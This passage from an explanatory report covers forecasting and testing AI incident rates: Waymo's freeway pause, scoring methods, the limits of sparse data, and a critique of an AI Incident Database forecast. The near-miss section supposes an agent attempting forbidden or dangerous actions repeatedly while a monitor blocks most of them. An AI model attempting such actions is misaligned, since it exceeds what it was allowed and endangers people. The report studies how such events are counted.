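Unlike Cruise's suspension, Waymo's pause stops only freeway driving. Some trips move to city streets, and others are not taken. The engineer Philip Koopman, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), says airport trips are especially vulnerable.

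Suppose that in early November a forecaster expected 20 million miles in December, 3 million of them on freeways. After the pause, half of the freeway miles move to streets and the other half disappear. All the figures in this table are invented, including the freeway share, which Waymo's safety page does not give.

| | Forecast before the pause | Forecast after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Street miles | 17 million | 18.5 million |
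| Freeway miles | 3 million | 0 |
| Injury crashes (0.7 per million street miles, 0.3 per million freeway miles) | 12.8 | 13.0 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Crashes with serious injuries (0.01 and 0.05 per million) | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Total miles fall by 7.5%, but injury crashes rise slightly because street driving causes more of them per mile. Serious injuries fall by 42%. A forecaster who updated only the total mileage would predict 11.8 injury crashes instead of 13.0, and might later conclude from the higher average rate that the software had gotten worse. Using separate hazard rates for streets and freeways avoids this error.

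For closed-lane entries, the effect is much larger. There were eleven in the 41 days before the ban, or about eight a month, and without driverless freeway trips the expected number is zero. Waymo is still testing on freeways with human specialists behind the wheel. Because they can intervene, a forecaster should count those miles separately.

A longer forecast depends on when freeway rides return. The spring pause lasted about two months and ended when Waymo chose to resume. This time the DMV, which has set no date, must first accept that Waymo has corrected the problem. Waymo was still working on the fix on November 20, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A forecaster needs a probability for each possible return date and an estimate of how well the fix will work. If freeway driving returned to its autumn level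 and the fix prevented half of the entries, about four entries a month would remain.

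## Testing forecasts against sparse records

A forecast of incidents can look nearly right because an error in exposure offsets an error in the hazard. An evaluator has to score exposure and hazard separately to find out what the forecaster got wrong. A developer that counts its sessions can check the exposure forecast almost exactly, but the hazard estimate is much harder to check because so few incidents occur.

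### Scoring exposure and hazard separately

In this invented example, a forecaster expects 20 incidents next quarter and 30 occur.

| | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million | 3 |
| Incidents per million uses | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Incidents | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |

People used the system three times as much as the forecaster expected, and each use was half as dangerous as forecast. Someone who saw only the last row would think that the forecaster had moderately underestimated the danger.

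Recalculating the forecast for the exposure that occurred tests the hazard estimate. At 2 incidents per million uses, 30 million uses should have produced 60 incidents. If that hazard had been right, the Poisson chance of 30 or fewer incidents would have been about 1 in 70,000.

The forecaster may still have a valid explanation for the miss. The outcome is *recorded* incidents per use, so it would also halve if the reporting probability halved. The developer might also have tripled use because its private tests showed that the model was unusually safe. In that case, 2 per million could have been a good estimate for the original plan. A forecaster can address this second problem by publishing a hazard for each exposure plan, so that the evaluator can test the one for the plan the developer followed.

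The exposure forecast needs its own score. A common choice is the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse forecasts have lower scores. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probabilities they believe. The log score also splits neatly into the two parts:

log P(exposure and count) = log P(exposure) + log P(count, given exposure)

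In the staged-release example at the start, the forecaster gave a 30% chance that the developer would keep the model at trial scale, where the expected number of incidents was 0.12. If the developer does so and no incident occurs, the exposure score is log 0.3 = −1.20 and the incident score is −0.12, so nearly all of the penalty comes from misjudging what the developer would do.

A count test on the recalculated forecast assumes that incidents did not affect exposure during the period. If they did, the evaluator can measure each gap between incidents by the number of incidents expected during it, instead of in days. For example, the earlier system, whose use halved after each incident, had a forecast hazard of 0.05 per million uses. The first incident came after 40 million uses, a gap of 2.0 expected incidents, and the second after another 20 million, a gap of 1.0. If the hazard forecast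 is right, such gaps follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, however the developer reacted to the recorded incidents.

### Scores, intervals and count tests

The log score also penalises forecasts that are too confident. The earlier forecast of 15 incidents for version 2 came in two forms, a Poisson forecast that treated the hazard as known and a wider one that accounted for the uncertainty from having seen only six incidents.

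| | Probability of exactly 15 incidents | Log score | Probability of exactly 28 incidents | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard treated as known | 10.2% | −2.3 | 0.09% | −7.1 |
| Hazard uncertain | 5.4% | −2.9 | 1.0% | −4.6 |

The narrow forecast scores slightly better if the central estimate is right, and much worse if it is far off.

*Interval coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecaster's stated ranges. For 90% intervals, it should be about 90%. Coverage is easy to understand but takes many forecasts to measure. An evaluator would need about 70 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of noticing that supposed 90% intervals cover only 80% of outcomes. A forecaster can also get good coverage just by giving very wide ranges, so an evaluator should report the width of the ranges too.

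Seismologists check total counts with a *number test*, which the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) uses. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) defines it with two probabilities, calculated from repeated simulations of the forecast:

δ₁ = P(*N* ≥ observed count)

δ₂ = P(*N* ≤ observed count)

A very small δ₁ means the forecast was too low, and a very small δ₂ means it was too high. A two-sided 5% test rejects the forecast if either is below 2.5%. In the example with 30 incidents, the original forecast of 20 has a δ₁ of 2.2%, so it fails for being too low. The recalculated forecast of 60 fails for being too high. Testing the published count would therefore lead the forecaster to raise a hazard estimate that was already double the true one.

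The result of the number test also depends on how much variation the forecast allows. *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing* (2016) finds that earthquake counts do not follow a Poisson distribution, especially in catalogues that include smaller earthquakes. One reason is that earthquakes trigger others, and *Statistical Distributions of Earthquake Numbers* (2009) shows that this triggering can produce a negative binomial distribution. Even the negative binomial can understate the chance of extreme counts, so *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing* proposes using smoothed past counts for short periods. AI incidents that share a flaw also make counts vary more than a Poisson forecast allows. If version 2 had 24 incidents, the Poisson forecast of 15 would fail the number test, while the wider forecast would pass.

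*High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) modifies a likelihood test so that every simulation has the same number of earthquakes as the real record. The test then checks how well the forecast predicted where earthquakes happened and how large they were, without penalising it again for predicting the wrong total.

AI forecasters could use the same idea to separate hazard errors from changes in reporting. Suppose a forecaster expected 8 incidents from a chatbot and 2 from an agent, and 10 of each occurred. If reporting had doubled for both products, that could explain the total of 20, but the agent's expected share would still be a fifth. The chance of the agent having 10 or more of the 20 incidents would be 0.26%. If exposure was as forecast and reporting changed equally for both products, the forecaster almost certainly misjudged their relative hazards.

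### How much a few incidents can show

Passing a test is weak evidence for a forecast when the test could not have detected a serious error. A test's *power* is the chance that it detects an error of a given size. This table assumes exposure is known and uses one-sided Poisson tests, which reject a correct forecast at most 5% of the time.

| Incidents expected | Count needed to show that the hazard is higher | Chance of detecting a true doubling | Chance of detecting a true halving |
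|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 10 | 54% | 29% |
| 10 | 16 | 84% | 44% |
| 20 | 29 | 97% | 79% |

If a forecast expects 5 incidents, observing 9 is not enough to reject it, because a Poisson count with a mean of 5 reaches 9 or more about 7% of the time. Rejecting it at the 5% level takes at least 10 incidents, so the test would detect a doubling of the incident rate only about 54% of the time. Improvements are even harder to confirm. With 1 incident expected, a count of zero does not show that the system has improved, because it would occur 37% of the time without any improvement.

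Allowing for extra variation reduces the power further. With 5 incidents expected and a negative binomial φ of 6, the test rejects the forecast only if there are 12 or more incidents, and its chance of detecting a doubling falls from 54% to 34%. Waiting a year instead of a quarter would raise the expected count from 5 to 20, but by then the developer may have released several new versions, and the test would apply to a mixture of them.

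Sparse data also make it hard to choose between models. Abraham and colleagues had 75 driverless-car incidents over 128 months, and 57% of the months had none. They fitted a model in which risk moves between six hidden states. They chose that number to match their six phases of risk, because the counts were too sparse to choose it by the usual statistical comparison.

### A forecast of the AI Incident Database

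At a forecasting hackathon in 2025, a team fitted a model to yearly totals from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and projected 1,902 recorded incidents in 2030, with a 90% interval of about 1,250 to 2,500. The model is a Poisson regression whose main input is time. It gives recent years more weight and lets the growth rate change in 2021, when counts began to climb faster. A second regression divides each total among seven kinds of risk. The team used simulations to estimate the uncertainty.

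The team describes this as a 6- to 11-fold increase by 2030, from a baseline of 215 incidents. They date that baseline to 2025 in the text but to 2024 in their table. Compared with the model's 2025 median of 302, the increase is 4- to 8-fold.

Repeating one year's growth rate gives almost the same forecast as the model. In the team's data, incidents rose 44%, from 149 in 2023 to 215 in 2024. Continuing that growth gives 310 in 2025, 448 in 2026 and 1,941 in 2030, compared with the model's 302, 438 and 1,902. The 2030 figure therefore depends on one recent growth rate continuing for six years. If growth slowed to 25% a year after 2025, the model's 2025 total of 302 would reach only about 920 by 2030. The team acknowledges that growth would probably level off once AI was fully adopted, and that the forecast does not allow for new policies.

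The model does not include exposure, so nobody can recalculate the forecast for the amount of AI use that occurred. If 2030 has 1,000 incidents instead of 1,902, the forecaster will not know whether people used AI less than expected, AI became safer or editors recorded fewer cases. The model also prevents totals from falling, so it cannot forecast a drop caused by a long pause by a major developer or a cut in the database's staff.

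In the backtest, the team forecast each year from 2022 to 2024 using incidents from earlier years. It compared the results with a simple baseline, the average of the last three years scaled up by recent growth. The baseline's 2022 error in this table is calculated from its other two errors and its average.

| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 7 | 3 |
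| 2023 | 149 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model had a lower average error than the baseline but a higher error in two of the three years. Its advantage came entirely from 2024, when incidents rose sharply. The team reasonably argues that a model should be judged on how it handles such surges, but one surge is very little evidence. The model's forecasts were also too low in all three years.

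The test was easier than a real forecast would have been. A forecaster at the end of 2021 would not have known that a new period of growth had just begun, yet the model includes a change in that year. The training data also contained old incidents that editors had added later. Every forecast in the backtest was for one year ahead, so the backtest is little evidence of how well the model predicts 2030.

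The team adjusted the width of its 90% intervals until they gave good results on the same three years. The intervals contained two of the three totals at a setting of about 0.60 and all three at the chosen setting of 0.686. Reporting this as successful coverage is circular, because the team chose the setting to produce it.

Three years are too few to validate the intervals. True 90% intervals would contain all three outcomes 73% of the time, but intervals that covered only 60% of outcomes would still do so 22% of the time. The team gives the average relative width of the backtest intervals as 1.68, apparently as a multiple of the yearly total. By that measure, the 2030 interval is only 0.66 wide. A forecast five years ahead should be less certain than one a year ahead, so the 2030 interval is probably much too narrow.

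### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The median forecast for 2025 was 302 incidents, 17% below the 362 reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and 25% below the estimate of 403 that includes additions from May to July 2026. The gap could be larger, because Atherton lists another 33 incidents from 2025 among the entries for February to April, and the AI Index may have taken its count before editors added some of them.

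Part of the gap comes from a difference in the data. The team counted 215 incidents for 2024, while the AI Index counted 233, perhaps because the team kept only incidents with a risk classification. Reducing the 2025 counts in the same proportion gives 334 and 372, making the forecast 10% to 19% too low. This error is still notable because the team already had data for part of 2025 and had scaled them up to a full year.

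Some of the extra incidents reflect editors' choices. Between May and July, editors added 41 incidents for 2025, and six of them concern Kosovo, where Atherton had searched old news reports. A forecaster could not have predicted that search, even with a perfect understanding of AI risk.

It is too early to judge the forecast of 438 incidents for 2026. Atherton lists 13 incidents from 2026 in the batch that ended in January, and the next two batches bring the total to 166 by the end of July. If the same share of later entries concerned 2026, the database had about 215 incidents from 2026 by 20 September.

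Correcting for the delay in adding incidents gives a rough estimate of the final total for 2026. In January, the database held 346 incidents from 2025. Editors had added 82 of these since the start of November, so it held about 264 at the end of October 2025, or 65% of the 403 now estimated for that year. At the pace of August and September, the database would hold about 254 incidents from 2026 by the end of October 2026. If that is also 65% of the total, 2026 will end up with about 390 incidents, and the forecast of 438 would be 12% too high. This estimate assumes that editors will add old incidents at the same rate as last year, so it cannot rule out 438.

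### Near misses

If a record has too few incidents to test a forecast, near misses might help. If near misses are ten times as common as incidents, a period with 5 expected incidents has 50 expected near misses, and a test on the near misses would almost always detect a doubling of their rate.

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note that other high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. They also list basic unsettled questions, such as where a near miss ends and an incident begins, and whether repeated failures count once or many times. An agent that tries the same forbidden action 50 times in an hour could add one failure or 50 to the record.

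Incidents are also hard to detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. Near misses have no victims to complain, so they will probably go unnoticed more often.

Near misses can also move in the opposite direction from incidents. In a hypothetical example, a developer improves the monitor that blocks its agent's dangerous actions.

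| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions attempted | 60 | 60 |
| Blocked (near misses) | 48 | 57 |
| Completed (incidents) | 12 | 3 |

Near misses rise by 19% while incidents fall by 75%, so using near misses as a substitute for incidents would wrongly suggest that the agent had become more dangerous. The developer should instead forecast the number of attempts and the share that the monitor blocks, and test each forecast separately. This requires a count of attempts that succeeded unnoticed, which is the hardest number to get.

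### Pooling developers

Combining records from several developers also increases the expected count. Suppose the forecast is 5 incidents at each of five developers, or 25 in total. A combined test would reject the forecast if there were at least 34 incidents. If the hazard doubled at all five developers, the test would detect the change about 99% of the time. If it doubled at only one, the combined test would detect it just 26% of the time, compared with 54% for a test of that developer alone.

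Pooling works best when the systems are alike. In the driverless-car example, combining data from different cities improved predictions, but the cars all came from one company. AI developers have different customers and safeguards, and they may define incidents differently. Their models can also share a weakness, so 25 incidents across the five companies may all come from one attack and provide much less evidence than 25 independent incidents.

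An evaluator can avoid assuming equal hazards across developers by summing the log scores of their forecasts instead of their incidents. Each forecast uses that developer's own hazard and exposure. The total shows whether a forecasting method works across developers, though it can hide one bad forecast among several good ones.

### Frozen copies of the data

A fair backtest uses only the records available at the time of the forecast. Incidents can be reported long after they happen, with an average delay of 170 days in Abraham and colleagues' driverless-car data. AIID has published weekly copies of its database since March 2021. An analyst could use these to repeat the hackathon backtest with only the entries available at the end of each year, and to measure how quickly editors fill in past months. The weekly copies would also help with *nowcasting*, estimating the present number of incidents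 from incomplete reports. McGregor (2026) concludes in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that nowcasting AI incidents is possible "but also super hard".

Five years of copies of the incident record give only a handful of yearly forecasts to test. Monthly forecasts would give more, but neighbouring months share the same models, editors and news stories, so the tests would not be fully independent. Seismologists have much longer records. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) tests forecasts against earthquakes from as far back as 1950. Even with a perfect copy of old data, analysts know what happened next and may choose a model that fits it, such as one that includes the 2021 change in growth. Testing a conditional forecast also requires old usage figures and exposure plans.

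### Simulated records

Analysts can test a forecasting method by choosing a hazard, a response rule and a reporting probability, simulating thousands of histories and checking whether the method recovers the right answer. With 1,000 histories, its 90% intervals should contain the outcome between about 880 and 920 times.

Simulation is a good way to expose a faulty method. In the earlier example of a developer that restricted its more dangerous model, an analyst could use simulated records to find that the pooled forecast is too low by a factor of three, without waiting for any real incidents.

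A method that passes a simulation test has only been shown to work under the analyst's assumptions. If the simulated developer never uses private test results, the pooled estimate may pass easily and still fail in practice. Comparing the simulated records with real ones helps a little. For example, this comparison showed that Kolomiiets's model of runway incursions underestimated extreme counts. But with only a few AI incidents, many different simulators would look equally realistic.

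### Forecasts registered in advance

Publishing a forecast before the outcome is known prevents analysts from adjusting it to fit. The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked how many AI incidents and hazards in healthcare the OECD would report for February to May 2026. It specified the source and filter, divided the answers into ranges, and gave the totals for the same months of 2024 (59) and 2025 (103). In one snapshot, the crowd gave a 7% chance to a total from 75 to 104 and 0% to anything lower, which implies a chance of about 93% that the total would exceed the previous year's.

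The question specifies most of what the hackathon forecast left open. It would settle the total once the OECD had published its figures for May, so later additions would not count. Without a fixed cut-off date, a forecaster could choose either 362 or 403 as the total for 2025. A registered conditional forecast should also state the exposure plan, the response rule, the hazard for each plan and the score the evaluator will use.

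Registering a forecast in advance prevents the forecaster from changing it after the result is known, but it does not increase the test's statistical power, because one quarter still provides only one count. A forecaster who makes many predictions can also advertise only the successful ones unless someone keeps the full list. The questions that are easiest to settle concern published totals, which may have little to do with harm, as the comparison with California's crash filings suggested.

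### Judging estimates of very rare events

None of these substitutes can directly test a small probability of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster says a deployment has at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. By the rule of three, supporting this claim with 95% confidence would take about 3 / 0.01 = 300 years without a catastrophe, with the same exposure, hazard and safeguards throughout, but AI developers replace their models within months. Watching 300 similar deployments for one year would provide the same number of deployment-years, but the deployments would not be independent if they shared a model or faced the same attackers.

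A shorter record can hardly distinguish between competing forecasts. If one forecaster gives a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and another gives 5%, ten years without one favour the first forecaster by odds of only about 1.5 to 1. It would take 73 such years to reach odds of 20 to 1. A catastrophe in the first year would favour the second forecaster by 5 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

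An evaluator can still test the parts of a tail estimate that involve common events. If the estimate multiplies planned use by the rate of dangerous actions and the share that a monitor misses, the evaluator can check planned use against usage records and the other two in controlled tests. The evaluator also needs to test how the parts combine, because correct estimates of each part can still give the wrong total, as in the earlier five-step cyberattack example.

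The forecaster's assumptions deserve as much attention as the final number. An estimate that stays below 1% under every plausible assumption is more useful than one that ranges from 0.01% to 10%, even if both have the same central value. A forecaster's estimates should also be consistent with each other. For example, the chance of a loss above $1 billion cannot exceed the chance of a loss above $100 million, and if the hazard per use is fixed, both should rise as planned use grows.

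Finally, an evaluator can check the severity curve at loss sizes that have already occurred. Among 20 losses above $1 million, the two invented curves described earlier, with shapes of 0.5 and 1, predict 0.7 and 2 losses above $10 million, which are too close to tell the curves apart. Among 200, they predict about 7 and 20, so a count near either number would be strong evidence against the other curve. But even a curve that is right at $10 million could be wrong at $1 billion, where the largest losses may come from a kind of failure that has not happened yet.
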